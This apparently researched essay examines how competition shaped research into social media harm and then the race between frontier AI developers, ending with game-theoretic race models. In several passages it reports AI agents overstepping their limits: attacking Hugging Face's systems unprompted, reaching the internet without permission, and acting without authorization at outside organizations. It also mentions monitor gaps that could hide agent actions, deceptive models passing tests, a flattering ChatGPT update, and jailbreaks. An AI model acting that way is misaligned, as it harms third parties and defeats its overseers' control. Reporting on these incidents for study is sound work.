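Of the eight technologies, social media therefore gives the most support to the objection that some effects appear only in use. But researchers could have studied Facebook's effects before it reached everyone. It arrived at different colleges at different times, and many colleges already took part in a regular survey of students' health, so in 2005 the company could have paid for a comparison of colleges with and without Facebook. Few people then suspected that a student directory might harm mental health, and economists did not publish the comparison until 2022.

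### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Braghieri and colleagues recorded when Facebook reached 775 American colleges and combined those dates with more than 430,000 survey responses from 2000 to 2008. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that gained access with the change over the same period at colleges where access did not change. For example, if a measure of depression rose by 3 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, they would attribute the 2-point difference to Facebook. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

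Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus and might feel left out. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. Both findings suggest that students felt worse because they compared their lives with what they saw on Facebook.

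More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, so the groups differed from the start, although the economists allowed for a separate steady trend in each group. The survey did not ask students whether they used Facebook. The site was also much simpler then, with no endless stream of videos chosen by an algorithm, so the result may not apply to today's apps.

### Paying people to quit

Before the 2020 American election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran the largest experiment on quitting social media, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups were offered money to quit, a difference in their results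 was less likely to come only from what they expected quitting to do.

People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. By comparison, the average improvement from psychological treatment in one review was 0.27. Participants spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, so the experiment largely compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps. It also could not measure the effect of a whole community quitting together.

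Bursztyn and colleagues examined that question with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much money they would need to turn off an account for four weeks, and then how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university to do the same. Some answers led to real offers, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
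|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Amount users and non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

The first row makes both apps look valuable, but the third suggests that the average user would rather nobody on campus had them. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wanted everyone to quit, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok stayed mainly for fear of missing out. A new competitor might not help these students, because if it became popular, they would fear missing out on that too.

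The result is weaker for Instagram, where only 46% of users would have paid for everyone to quit. For TikTok the figure was 60%, but only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it. Some students may like a month's break from the app alongside their friends without wanting to lose it permanently.

### Why some researchers doubt the harm

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019, using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, argued in 2024 that mental health problems may often lead young people to use social media more, rather than the reverse.

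Correlational studies can also miss an effect. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from those of their experiment in unpredictable directions. The experiment supports the sceptics' view that the average effect is small, but not the view that there is no effect. Even if the average effect is small, a few people could be seriously harmed.

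The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that social media caused most of the recent rise in mental illness among young people. Even Braghieri and colleagues, using assumptions they call relatively strong, attributed only about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students to Facebook's introduction.

### What the company learned

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, could study all this with data that outsiders lacked. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, provided the documents that Wells and colleagues described. They showed that in 2019 and 2020 the company's researchers used surveys, interviews and diaries to study how Instagram affected teenagers. About a third of teenage girls with body-image problems said Instagram made them feel worse. Many teenagers wanted to use Instagram less but felt they had to be on it, much like the students in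 Bursztyn's experiment.

Facebook's head of research disputed the coverage in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), writing that 22% of the same girls said Instagram made them feel better about their bodies and 45.5% said it made no difference. On 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some findings came from only 40 teenagers, and none of the research measured cause and effect. These are fair points, but they were also reasons to run an experiment.

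Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a court filing by American school districts about Project Mercury, a study Meta ran in 2020. According to the filing, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work, and that one employee compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. According to LegalReader, Meta's spokesman replied that the study was a pilot and had failed to separate the effect of quitting from people's expectations about it.

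That problem is real, and the filing contains only quotations that the plaintiffs chose. But a better design was available, because Meta's researchers were working on Allcott and colleagues' experiment that same year. Meta also gave the independent academics the final say over what to publish, so it did not suppress all the findings it helped produce.

### Why the findings stayed private

No American law required Facebook to disclose its research, whereas drug companies have to give regulators their trial results. When two senators asked for Facebook's research in August 2021, the company said it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion. Outside scientists could not easily repeat the studies, because they lacked the company's records of what each user saw. As Przybylski told Wells and colleagues, "we can't study the active ingredient." Ethyl had controlled most research on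 leaded petrol, but anyone with the right equipment could still measure lead.

Employees also had reasons not to listen to the researchers. One former researcher said, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses." In March 2021, researchers proposed showing teenagers less celebrity content about fashion and beauty, and a colleague objected that celebrities with perfect lives were key to the app. The company tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts. Hiding them did not improve users' well-being, but executives argued for releasing the feature as an option, partly because it would look good to parents and the press.

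Publishing unflattering research would have given critics and plaintiffs evidence against Facebook, while a rival that had done no research would have had nothing to publish. So competition can discourage a company from learning about harm, or at least from writing it down. Competition is a less convincing explanation for the first few years, because Facebook had few close substitutes while it was spreading through colleges.

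### British and European laws

Governments began regulating the design of these services long after the services became popular. The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. They must assess their risks to users every year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue under the European law and 10% under the British one.

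Neither law requires approval before launch, but both require companies to assess the risks of major changes before making them. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards could be addictive, and that August TikTok agreed to withdraw them from the EU permanently. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

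### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies risk penalties of up to A$109.2 million, according to Safe on Social's *We Banned Social Media From Our Children* (2026), while children and parents face none. In principle, people caught in a product market trap might want such a rule, since it is meant to take their friends off the platforms too.

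Most children stayed on social media after Australia banned under-16s from having accounts. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell only from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months. The share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. About half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had never asked them to verify their age. These figures come from the regulator, which is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years.

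An independent study of 408 adolescents found similarly little change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake or borrowed accounts. In the regulator's survey, daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026).

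These early results show that enforcement was weak. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, and opponents have challenged the ban in the High Court. The results cannot show whether children would be happier if their whole peer group left social media. Because the ban started everywhere on the same day, researchers also cannot compare places with and without it, as they could with Facebook's arrival at colleges.

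Other governments are acting before the answer is known. Britain has announced plans for its own social media restrictions on under-16s, Khaama Press reports, while France's top court blocked a ban for children under 15.

### The American trials of 2026

American law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta had appealed by July. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury had found Meta liable for harming children. Penalties in that case came to $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*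 (2026).

In late October Meta settled with two more teenagers. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that this left Snap, which owns Snapchat, as the only defendant expected to face trial in their case. About 9,800 injury cases were still pending in November.

A jury decides whether a company harmed a particular person, so these verdicts do not settle how social media affects most users. But lawsuits have forced companies to hand over unpublished internal documents, including those about Project Mercury.

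The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys-general about $18 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of this unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements with the states. The Straits Times adds that those companies would have to make similar product changes, such as limiting daily screen time. If only Meta set such limits, teenagers could spend the time on a rival's app. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to want a common rule, although it will keep the $5.3 billion if its rivals refuse.

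## Artificial intelligence since 2022

Social media companies kept private much of what they learned about harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, publicly admit that they do not fully understand how their products work. By late 2026 the heads of the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also calling for limits on AI development. Both companies had spent most of the previous four years racing to release better models.

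### What developers understand about their models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train one in two main stages:

1. *Pretraining.* The model predicts the next word in a piece of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. The computer repeats this over trillions of words.
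2. *Further training.* People or automated graders score the model's answers, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The developers choose the text and the scoring, but nobody writes the rules that the model ends up following. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the process to growing a plant. A gardener provides water, light and a trellis but does not design each branch.

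Developers therefore rely on what tests show about a model's behaviour. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without giving a dangerous answer. Its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 30,000 failures a day if people had 100 million conversations with it daily. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Amodei adds that such tests are unreliable for detecting deception, since a deceptive model might behave well during the test.

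Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Early researchers hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept, but most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Researchers then found a mathematical way to identify combinations of neurons that match clearer concepts. Researchers at Anthropic identified more than 30 million such combinations in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

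They can also trace some of the steps between concepts. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates the concept of Texas, then combines it with the concept of a capital to reach Austin. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In another experiment, one team deliberately trained a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

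Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in 5–10 years, although Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, developers would probably have extremely powerful models for several years before they could reliably examine them.

The gap was still large in 2026. Airlines and nuclear companies use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, called for similar documents in AI but acknowledged that making them as rigorous would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company could not yet fully rely on training to make its models behave well, so it depended heavily on confining and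 monitoring them during training.

Monitoring also has gaps. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. One could have hidden from the company's monitors hundreds of actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

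### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called that version a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI knew about one of ChatGPT's main faults at launch and warned in the announcement that it sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. By one widely quoted estimate, 100 million people were using it within two months.

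Google had announced a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but had let only a limited number of people try it. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Google's executives had told employees the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up, because errors would damage its reputation. Later that month the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched one in its Bing search engine the next day.

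Both launches went badly. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that a Google manager had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. Microsoft's chatbot insulted some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had limited each conversation to five questions.

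Google's change of course is some of the best evidence that competition caused haste. The company could not have learned much more about how chatbots worked between November and February, but it had gained a rival with millions of users. However, ChatGPT had also shown that people wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its mistakes, which might have persuaded Google to release one even if it had not feared losing customers.

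Other developers had also held models back. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and spent more than six months testing it. Forecasters hired by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months would help avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the same day. Microsoft's chatbot had already been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

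A magazine article reposted on Readwise describes Anthropic, too, "sprinting" to keep pace with competitors in early 2025, in the days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Amodei was also about to close an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

### Safety policies with exceptions for competition

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous, and promised to pause training if those safeguards fell behind. But in a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. If it did, it would acknowledge the risk publicly and urge the American government to regulate.

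OpenAI added a similar clause to its policy in April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's policy was less explicit, but said that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

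The reasoning behind these clauses is that caution achieves little if a rival is already doing the dangerous thing. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so a second may add little danger. But it is a poor argument about losing control of a model, because every poorly controlled model is a separate risk. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second raises the total risk from 1% to almost 2%.

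Anthropic went further in the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is unusually direct evidence for the claim about competition, because the company made pausing depend on how close its rivals were.

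### The defence of gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually is the best way to learn about them, which Koh and Sanguanmoo would call learning by doing. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version and looking for signs of misuse between releases. In a February 2023 essay, Altman argued that society should get used to increasingly capable AI in stages, because nobody can work out everything in a laboratory.

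Some things about a model are hard to learn without releasing it. Users constantly invent "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and Amodei wrote in 2025 that people could discover these only by trying them. Millions of users will try far more prompts than any team of testers. De Havilland could not strengthen a Comet in flight, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet can change or withdraw it within hours.

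Amodei used a related argument against the 2023 proposal to pause AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or autonomous attacks. He compared using them to study these behaviors to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If he was right, researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, despite the extra time.

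That argument is more convincing for studying how models behave than for studying how they work internally. Anthropic's own researchers developed their methods for finding concepts by working on small models, then used them to identify the 30 million concepts in a model released in March 2024. Extra time in 2023 could have helped them get further before developers built more powerful models.

The defence also depends on releases being small and slow enough to learn from. OpenAI had offered earlier models to software developers since 2020, but ChatGPT gained tens of millions of users within weeks of its launch. AI companies now replace their best models every few months, so any effect that takes years to develop, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on AI at work, will appear long after the model that caused it has been replaced.

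Models can cause accidental harm while they are still being trained or tested, a newer problem that gradual release does not prevent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei reported similar but less severe incidents at other developers, including Anthropic.

Developers also use new models in their own work before selling them. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied to Amodei's essay by suggesting that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect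 customers, but a company could still use an untested model to build the next one, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice its faults.

### Do unreliable models lose customers?

If customers want reliable AI, competition should to some extent reward the developers who understand their models best. Amodei observed in 2025 that businesses avoided AI for many high-stakes tasks because nobody could set firm limits on its errors. Mortgage lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain their decisions. Amodei said Anthropic would try to make money from interpretability in industries that value explanations, and encouraged competitors to invest in it too if they didn't want Anthropic to have that advantage.

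Employees can have a similar effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in them, and calls this a "race to the top". The account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. But he gives no figures, and Anthropic benefits from people believing it.

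The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that to lead by example Anthropic has to stay near the front, and that doing so makes others race faster towards more powerful AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, partly concedes the point, acknowledging that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can still influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly.

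Customers sometimes prefer the worse product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that users who tried the update before its release had liked it, while some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, and admitted that this was a mistake.

Customers also have little reason to punish a company for harm to others. The Straits Times reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. An organization harmed this way may not be a customer, in which case it can't respond by switching to a competitor. The New Yorkers who breathed exhaust from cars that should have failed inspection were in the same position. The market is therefore likely to improve accuracy and convenience faster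 than control of agents.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

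The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They know how their companies make decisions, so their account of the pressure deserves weight. But it is also convenient for executives, who can blame the race when they could have chosen to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment urging developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

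In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months, agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wrote that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI worse.

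Dario Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic would do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and governments would do the same later. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was also supportive, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

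Agreeing on details has been harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, from October, describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and expresses doubt that all the frontier developers will agree on one. The evaluators have also had less access than the companies promised, according to thezvi, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Competition can thus obstruct the measures meant to control it.

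In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front, so Amodei's proposal would benefit Anthropic commercially even if he is sincere. A better test of his sincerity is what Anthropic was prepared to give up while its rivals carried on.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

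Both leading companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet without permission. The company strengthened its security and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

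OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a product that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related work, and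 that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a long delay. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it was giving up half its lead. Freedom Bunker also claims that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, at least one major rival kept releasing models while Anthropic slowed down.

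These decisions are evidence against a strong version of the claim, that competition prevents any company from stopping. OpenAI paused even though, according to Karpf, Anthropic was beating it. In a 30 November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the cost of pausing as real, though The Free Press Journal's account of the essay gives no figure.

But most of the restraint came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused in September in direct response to an incident. Amodei said that no incident had triggered Anthropic's delay, but he had written in September that the Hugging Face attack was one of the two things that convinced him to slow down, and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of learning before deployment, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and kept the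 model from customers. Still, OpenAI made that decision about two months after the July attack, when it was under heavy scrutiny.

Anthropic's other new rule is more clearly precautionary, because it is meant to prevent a kind of loss of control over AI development that has not yet happened. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei explains that this gives human researchers more time to study the model before it helps to build the next one (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

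Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Comparing that with the 14 days Anthropic chose for itself may give a rough idea of how cautious he thinks one company can be on its own.

Companies also have to guess what their rivals are doing. In its essay, OpenAI complained that it often made decisions about safety without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey had to guess too, and they greatly overestimated their risk of losing a race. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next word, so that others can follow its progress. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some kinds of improvement. Outsiders cannot check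 OpenAI's figures either. Better information could also make a company hurry more if it showed that a rival was closer than the company had thought.

### Investors and China

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) argues that they had to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion over five years to expand AI. They need profits to pay for this expansion, and their customers can switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and run.

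Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and UA.News reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. Anthropic may have felt freer to slow down once it had the money, or it may have wanted to look responsible to investors and governments. Investors do not always want speed, since a disaster could cost them heavily, as the 737 MAX cost Boeing's shareholders. The planned sale did not stop OpenAI from pausing in September, but 11 days was too short to test how long investors would tolerate a delay.

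Rivalry with China adds a separate pressure, because American companies would still face competitors abroad even if they all agreed to slow down. In 2025 Amodei predicted that if the two countries reached powerful AI at the same time, geopolitics would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He wanted the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, gain a lead of a year or two and use part of that time for interpretability. His September 2026 plan kept that condition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted stronger protection against the theft of American models.

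Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each country can thus cite the other as a reason not to wait.

Amodei and Thezvi disagree about how much time the rivalry with China leaves. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6–12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to manage the risk. Either way, the Chinese threat does little to explain the haste of early 2023, when Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Microsoft. It may better explain why governments have since been reluctant to slow the companies down.

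## Models and an experiment on the race between AI developers

Researchers have built mathematical models of the AI race because nobody can rerun it with fewer companies or a binding speed limit. Haste produces poorer work in Hill and Stein's model of scientists, but in models of the AI race it can also cause a disaster that ruins every competitor, including the careful ones.

### Cutting safety to win

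*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a team that chooses more safety is less likely to win.

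The teams also differ in how much they mind a rival winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, calls this enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing anything below 0.3, and with an enmity of 1 it would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose 0.4. Extra teams tend to increase the danger because they make it more likely that another team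 is close behind the leader.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds, more surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and the enmity is 1. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%. A team that knows its rival is only just ahead knows it could win with a small cut in safety, so the rival has to cut its own safety too.

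This seems to count against plans such as OpenAI's promise to publish a measure of its AI models' progress, although the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other.

### More competitors, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

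With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A simplified example shows how this can be rational. Suppose two companies are certain to race, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 20, including any that stayed out. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a prize worth 10. A third company that stays out can expect to lose 10. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, it can expect to lose only 8.3. Joining would still be better for it than staying out even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 57%.

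According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the risks of advanced AI while investing billions in it. It also gives firms an honest reason to want a common rule, because it would relieve the pressure on them to keep up. But executives who only wanted to keep out new competitors might say the same things, so the model cannot show which motive executives have.

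The model also gives a reason to be cautious about limiting companies' computing power. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk when there are only a few firms, because they use some of the extra for safety, but it increases the risk when there are many.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more bleakly, that the risk of an AI catastrophe may not slow companies down. A large possible loss usually gives an investor a reason to wait. But if a catastrophe would hurt a company equally whether it or its rival was ahead, the risk doesn't affect the company's choice between leading and following, and only the fear that the rival will move first is left. This assumes that the catastrophe is about equally likely whatever the company does. A company that could make it less likely by slowing down would still have a reason to do so.

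### When two firms can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms are racing if both develop at full speed, and pacing if both advance along the threshold at speed g.

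A firm's own development at full speed raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's lowers it at a rate β. If both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits, and suppose that the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant, λ. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

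pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1/(r − α + β + λ).

Suppose, only for illustration, that r = 0.10, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5. The last column of the table also assumes that α = 0.08 and β = 0.04.

| Hazard rate per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which can last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Either |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.1 | Pacing |

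At a hazard rate of 3%, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but they may still race. If both slow to half speed, each gives up 2 percentage points of yearly profit growth. A firm that slows alone gives up 4, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Slowing alone also reduces the risk only while that firm is ahead, since the risk depends on whichever firm's AI is more advanced.

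An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. The possible equilibria depend on the hazard rate:

- *Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 2% in the example,* racing is an equilibrium. Permanent pacing is not, because either firm would gain by breaking away.
- *Between 2% and (1 − g)α, or 4%,* both are equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race.
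- *Above 4%,* pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

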